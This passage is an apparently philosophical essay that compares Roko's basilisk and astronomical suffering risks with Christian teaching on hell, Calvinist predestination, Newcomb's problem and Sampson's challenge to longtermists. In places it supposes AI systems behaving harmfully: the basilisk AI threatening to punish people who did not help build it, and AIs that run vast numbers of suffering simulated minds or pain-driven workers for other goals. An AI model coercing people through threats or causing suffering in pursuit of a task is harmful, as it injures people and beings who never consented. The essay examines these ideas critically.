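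Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that he could not yet prove that a good decision theory would ignore blackmail. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. Nor has anyone formally shown that theories like his give in to blackmail. The closest candidate is updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai. In its standard form, it chooses the best overall policy instead of the best single act, but it is not fully formalised either. So a person who refuses to give in has a sensible argument for refusing, but no formal proof.

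### Jonathan Edwards and the digital Calvinists

Mackie also raised the possibility that God has predestined the chosen for an infinite reward whatever they do, in which case wagering would achieve nothing. The basilisk therefore can't easily resemble both Pascal's wager and Calvin's doctrine, though writers have compared it to each.

The Calvinist comparison comes from Ed Simon's Orbiter essay *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*. Its title adapts that of a sermon the Calvinist minister Jonathan Edwards preached at Enfield, Connecticut, on 8 July 1741. Edwards told his listeners that God abhorred them and might cast them into hell at any moment, and they screamed and sobbed. Simon sees the same terror among the "Digital Calvinists" of LessWrong, who he says "very much do fear Roko's basilisk". He adds that the subject "remained banned" there.

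The dates count against Simon's account. His essay mentions the romance between Elon Musk and the musician Grimes as already over, so he wrote it after the couple first appeared together in public in 2018. Rob Bensinger had already announced the end of the ban in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* on 5 October 2015, and the 2016 survey had shown that most respondents had never feared the basilisk.

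Simon is more persuasive about the kind of fear involved. He observes that Edwards's listeners and the basilisk's believers were sure what reality was like but unsure of their own place in it. Roko's donors face something like this, because if the AI punishes the less generous half, no donor can know how much is enough without knowing what everybody else gave.

But a donor can improve the odds by giving more, whereas Calvin's God made his decree without regard to conduct. The basilisk punishes people for what they did or failed to do, which is much closer to the ordinary idea of judgement than Calvin's doctrine is. Edwards's sermon is a better match than the doctrine behind it, since he ended by urging his listeners to flee from the wrath to come. He wanted fear to change what they did, even though he believed their salvation depended entirely on God.

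### Signs of election and Newcomb's boxes

Calvinism comes closer to Roko's decision theory in the sociologist Max Weber's account of how believers lived with predestination. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), Weber argued that ordinary Calvinists found it unbearable not to know whether God had chosen them. Their pastors told them to treat doubt as a temptation and to work hard in their callings. Believers could take good works as a sign of salvation, but could not earn salvation through them.

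A person who considers only what their actions cause might conclude that God has already decided whether to save them, so they may as well enjoy themselves. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reason the same way. Weber's Calvinist behaves more like someone who takes one box. Living strictly is evidence that God has already chosen to save them, just as taking one box is evidence that the money is already in it, though neither act causes the outcome.

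Newcomb's problem and Calvinist predestination differ in why the act is evidence. Newcomb's predictor fills the box because it foresees your choice, whereas Calvin's God causes the good lives of the people he chooses. Calvinist predestination is more like an imaginary gene that causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it would not change your genes. Followers of Yudkowsky's theory take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in this one, because having the gene does not depend on a prediction of anyone's reasoning. On this theory, Weber's Calvinist gains nothing by working hard. Calvin opposed theologians who thought that God elects those whose faith he foresees, and their God is much closer to Newcomb's predictor.

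Roko also shifted part of the predicting from the AI to the donors. His AI comes after them and could look up what they gave, but they have to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky argues that they lack the knowledge to do this.

### People who have never heard

Roko's threat doesn't apply to people who know nothing about existential risk, and the Gospel of Luke (12:47–48) contains a similar rule. A servant who knew what his master wanted and didn't do it receives a severe beating, while a servant who didn't know receives a light one.

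Complete ignorance of the basilisk protects everyone from it, but Christians have never agreed on how far ignorance excuses people who have not heard the gospel. Paul writes in Romans that creation leaves people "without excuse" for failing to honour God. The Westminster Confession of 1647, a major Calvinist statement of faith, takes nearly the opposite position to the basilisk. It denies that people who do not profess Christianity can be saved, however diligently they live by the light of nature. Aquinas thought that if someone raised in the wilderness followed natural reason, God would send a preacher or reveal what was necessary inwardly. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that people who do not know the gospel through no fault of their own, and who sincerely seek God, may be saved.

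If ignorance protects people, spreading the message seems cruel. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), Annie Dillard tells a story about an Inuit hunter who asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he hadn't known about God and sin. The priest says no, and the hunter asks why the priest told him. A missionary can reply that the gospel is good news as well as a warning, and that people are better off knowing God even in this life. Roko offered his readers no such benefit, which was Yudkowsky's complaint when he deleted the post.

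The hunter learned what the priest believed God wanted, but readers of Roko's post learned only that some AI might make a threat, and nothing about how that AI would reason. If Yudkowsky is right about how much a victim would have to know, everyone who has read about the basilisk is still in the same position as someone who has never heard of it.

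## Are suffering risks a secular version of hell?

Suffering risks could harm beings that never heard a warning or refused a demand. Many of the possible victims are not human and don't exist yet. Researchers who study these risks seldom write about punishment. How much a suffering risk resembles hell depends on its cause.

### What counts as a suffering risk

In *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), Max Daniel (2017) rated risks by how many individuals they would affect and how badly. A fatal car crash is terrible for very few people. Human extinction would deprive all future generations of life, but the dead don't suffer. Daniel defined a suffering risk as one that would bring "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Even today's factory farming, which he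 thinks makes many animals' lives worse than not existing, is too small to qualify.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had argued for preventing such outcomes a year earlier, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). In a later revision, they measure the suffering against all the future suffering that people could expect and might influence. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, a smaller share than one person out of today's population. Yet there would be roughly a hundred trillion times as many unhappy beings as humans who have ever lived. So a suffering risk could come true in a future that almost everyone in it would call heaven. Most Christians who believe in hell also expect the saved and the damned to exist at the same time.

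Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the risks by cause:

- **Incidental risks** arise when someone causes suffering while pursuing another goal. An AI might run huge numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, without caring that they suffer.
- **Agential risks** arise when someone wants to do harm. A sadistic ruler with future technology could torment far more victims than any past tyrant.
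- **Natural risks** involve no powerful agent. Wild animals might be starving, falling ill and eating one another on a great many planets.

Baumann worries least about natural risks, since nobody has found life beyond Earth. If humans took wildlife to other planets, he would classify the resulting suffering as incidental rather than natural.

Incidental suffering could be hard to notice. Daniel points out that the first digital minds might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without knowing. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, which builds worker programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Kaj Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that a superintelligence could cause suffering on an astronomical scale but could also prevent it.

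### How likely are they?

Researchers disagree about how likely suffering risks are. Daniel thought they were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *S-risks*, guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, but says this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that nobody can calculate a precise probability, but argues that the probability is too high to ignore.

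In early 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that somebody would create one by 2050. Asked to suppose that the first appeared by 2040, the median respondent expected that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as a billion people. The experts disagreed about whether these minds would fare well or badly overall, but leaned slightly towards well. The pessimists mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training and designers who neglect welfare.

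These answers make one part of a suffering risk plausible, but they are not a forecast of astronomical suffering. A billion miserable digital minds would be a catastrophe but would fall far short of Daniel's definition. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are important.

The better argument for taking suffering risks seriously is that one could happen in many ways. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. The basilisk's threat, by contrast, works only if a series of conditions all hold. The argument from many routes is weaker if each has a chance of one in a billion, because ten of them still give only about one in 100 million. The routes are also not fully independent, as several require digital minds that can suffer. But the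 Center for Reducing Suffering points out that even if digital minds proved impossible, people could still farm animals on a cosmic scale.

### Who has compared them with hell?

Few people have argued in print that suffering risks are a secular version of hell. The critics who called the basilisk a religious idea were writing about Roko's argument, so their verdicts don't automatically apply to suffering risks.

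Daniel brought up hell himself, to reject part of the comparison. "This is not Pascal's wager!" he told his audience. He argued that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and that nobody can defend the claim that one kind of hell is more likely than another. Worries about suffering risks, he said, rest instead on scientific theories and knowledge of the world. Daniel overstates the role of hell in the wager, which needs only an infinite reward. A scientific account of how something might happen also doesn't supply its probability. But he is right that there is evidence to discuss. Wars and factory farms show that people can cause immense suffering without wanting it for its own sake.

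Yet he ended the same talk by describing possible futures ranging from "a hellish thunderstorm to the most beautiful summer day". People on rationalist and effective altruist forums also write about "hellscapes" and "AI hell". They use these terms to describe how bad the outcome would be, without implying anything about sin or judgement. Suffering risks and hell are closer in Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which some civilisations copy the minds of their dead into virtual hells to punish them.

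The table compares the three ideas in their usual forms.

| | Traditional hell | Roko's basilisk | Suffering risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the suffering? | God, as judge | A benevolent superintelligence | Indifferent or cruel agents, or nobody |
| What is it for? | Justice | Making people help to build the AI | Usually nothing, as it is a side effect; sometimes cruelty, revenge or coercion |
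| Do the victims deserve it? | Yes, according to the doctrine | No, as Roko admitted | No, though a vengeful agent might think so |
| How long does it last? | For ever | Roko gave no length | Perhaps for ages, but not for ever |
| Can people prevent it? | Usually by faith and repentance, but Calvin thought God's decree was fixed | Perhaps by refusing threats or not building the AI | Perhaps, through technology and politics, but the victims themselves are often powerless |

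Most suffering risks lack the first two elements of the traditional doctrine of hell that Andrei Buckareff and Allen Plug list in *Hell and the Problem of Evil*. Those elements are that some people will be in hell for an infinite time, and that they are there because they failed to meet a condition God set for avoiding it.

### Infinite punishment for a finite offence

The main purpose of retributive punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, Augustine saw hell this way, rather than mainly as a means to correct sinners, deter others or protect the innocent. His God would have the same reason to punish even if nobody had ever heard of hell. Roko's AI punishes only to influence what people do beforehand, so it would have no reason to punish if nobody had heard of its threat.

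Augustine's view doesn't explain why anyone deserves endless punishment. Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian, answered that the seriousness of an offence depends on how great the one it offends is. God is infinitely great, so even the slightest offence against him is infinitely serious. No finite amount of suffering could make up for it, so a sinner who is punished for it must suffer for ever or lose happiness for ever. Anselm imagined that God had forbidden you to look in a certain direction, and that looking seemed to be the only way to save all creation from destruction. He thought that looking would still be too grave a sin for you ever to make up for.

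Critics who accept retribution in general still reject Anselm's argument. They think guilt must depend partly on the offender, including how much that person understood. Augustinians seem to agree when they call Adam's sin especially grave because he had advantages that his descendants lack. If so, the gravity of a sin can't depend only on God's greatness. Anselm's argument also makes it hard to fit the punishment to the offence. A king who executed jaywalkers as well as murderers would be unjust, even if he gave the jaywalkers a gentler death. Defenders can say that hell is worse for some sinners than for others, but this doesn't explain why a minor offence should deprive someone of all hope of happiness.

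The Victorian writer George MacDonald rejected the retributive theory. He wrote that "suffering weighs nothing at all against sin" because it neither repairs the harm nor reconciles anyone. He thought justice required repentance, forgiveness and God's help in undoing the damage.

Researchers who study suffering risks have no such dispute, because they don't have to show that the victims deserve to suffer. A suffering risk is more like a famine or a child's illness, which believers also struggle to reconcile with a good God.

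### A hell that people choose

Many modern Christian philosophers defend hell by appealing to human freedom. Brendan Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, names freedom and God's justice as the two most common defences. On the freedom defence, God wants to save everyone, but some people reject him and are miserable without him. C. S. Lewis wrote that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside". God can't force people to accept him freely, so he risked losing some of them when he created them free.

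It is not obvious why anyone would reject God for ever. Richard Swinburne suggests that people can fix their characters so firmly on evil that they stop wanting anything better. Buckareff and Plug argue that a loving God would always let the damned leave, though some might never do so. William Lane Craig proposes that some people would freely reject God whatever he did. All these answers are controversial, and Craig's also requires God to know what each person would freely do in every possible situation. Critics object that someone who sees clearly what they are rejecting would have no reason to choose misery, and that someone under an illusion is not fully to blame. James Dominic Rooney (2024) defends the orthodox doctrine against arguments that damnation could never be a person's own fault.

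Unlike Lewis's rebels, the victims of a suffering risk, such as a caged hen or a simulated mind in a laboratory, can't choose to leave. But the suffering comes about in a similar way. Lewis's God doesn't want anyone to suffer but accepts the risk for the sake of freedom, and people who cause incidental suffering may dislike it but accept it for the sake of something else, such as cheap meat. The moral difference is large, because these people impose the suffering on victims who never chose it.

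### Cruelty and threats

Agential risks come closest to hell. Baumann includes retribution among their causes and mentions the extraordinarily cruel punishments that human courts have inflicted. A future regime might convict its enemies, copy their minds and torment the copies for thousands of years. Like hell, this would involve a judge, a verdict and victims whom the judge believed to be guilty. The remaining difference is that Christians believe God judges justly, while the regime could be wrong about everything. Even so, a theory that the worst offences deserve almost unlimited suffering would be dangerous if people who could inflict that suffering believed it.

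Althaus and Gloor describe another route, in which a ruthless group threatens to create suffering because its opponents are compassionate. The victims are hostages who need not have done anything, and the threat is meant to influence the opponents. Roko's AI, by contrast, threatens to punish the same donors whose money it wants.

Daniel illustrates coercion with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man called Matt wants Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that a few seconds for him become months of solitary confinement for her. He does this to make her obey, not because he is a sadist. Like Roko's AI, he uses suffering as an incentive, but he threatens Greta directly, so she doesn't have to work out what he might do.

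Neither story describes a suffering risk as it stands. Greta is one person, and Roko's AI would punish thousands of donors at most. The AI would have to run an immense number of copies of them before their suffering exceeded all the suffering that has ever occurred on Earth.

Researchers are looking for ways to make such threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* for 2026 includes plans for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. For example, an AI might treat some harmless event as if it were as bad as torture. A blackmailer could then threaten that event instead, and nobody would suffer if the bargaining failed. This idea has no equivalent in the retributive account of hell, where the suffering itself is meant to satisfy justice.

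### Sampson's challenge to longtermists

The philosopher Eric Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, asks what follows if hell might be real. He addresses secular longtermists, who think that protecting the long-term future is one of the most important things people can do. Many of them compare catastrophes by expected value, and Sampson wants them to include "religious catastrophe" in the comparison, in which trillions of people go to hell for ever because they rejected the true God or religion.

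Any earthly disaster is finitely bad, because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. An endless hell would be infinitely bad, or would at least keep getting worse without limit. Sampson also argues that such a hell is not especially improbable. By his figures, 57 per cent of humanity is Christian or Muslim. About 19 per cent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards theism. He supposes that a third of these, or about 6 per cent of the profession, believe in hell. Longtermists worry about nuclear war even though one estimate he lists puts its chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000.

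Sampson concludes that secular longtermists must either work to prevent religious catastrophe, perhaps by funding missionaries, or ignore it along with every other risk whose reduction has no greater expected value. He isn't asking them to believe in God, so he avoids the objection that people can't believe at will. They also can't escape the dilemma just by doubting that hell involves torment, since even annihilation would deprive each victim of an eternity of happiness.

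The user AgentMa posted Sampson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. One reader replied by inventing a religion in which, for each person condemned, an infinite number of people go to hell, all altered to feel more pain. If only the size of the stakes mattered, this religion should take priority over Christianity. This is a good objection to letting stakes outweigh every probability, however small. But Sampson accepts that people may ignore vanishingly small probabilities, so he can ignore a religion invented for the sake of argument.

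Other readers considered the probability of hell itself negligible. One remarked that the beliefs of "a bunch of apes" are evidence about ape psychology and little else. Another listed reasons for doubt, including that stories of hell are useful for controlling people and that many believers reject them. This reply works if those reasons justify a low enough probability. Sampson's 6 per cent is the share of philosophers who believe in hell, not the probability that hell exists, and those philosophers may be less sceptical than their colleagues. Still, calling a belief religious doesn't show that its probability is negligible, and a longtermist who privately gives hell a 1 per cent chance can't use this reply.

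Daniel's talk suggests a different answer. He warned effective altruists not to infer that the worst risk must be their top priority, because they also need to know whether they can reduce it and how many others are already trying. One reader of Sampson's summary argued that nobody can reliably reduce the risk of hell, because promoting the wrong religion might send more people there. In Calvin's view, missionaries cannot change how many people are damned, though Calvinists still preach because they think God works through preaching.

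The reader goes too far in calling the problem "entirely intractable". On strict readings of Christianity and Islam, an atheist who converts to either one escapes at least one threat of hell. Sampson would also have longtermists divide their money among religions according to how probable each is. They could pay for research into those probabilities before funding any missionaries.

Outside effective altruism, however, Christians and Muslims have been trying to save people from hell for centuries, and a secular charity would probably add little. This is a good reason for the charity to work on suffering risks instead, unless it treats hell as infinitely bad. In that case, even a tiny increase in one person's chance of salvation would outweigh any finite good it could do elsewhere.
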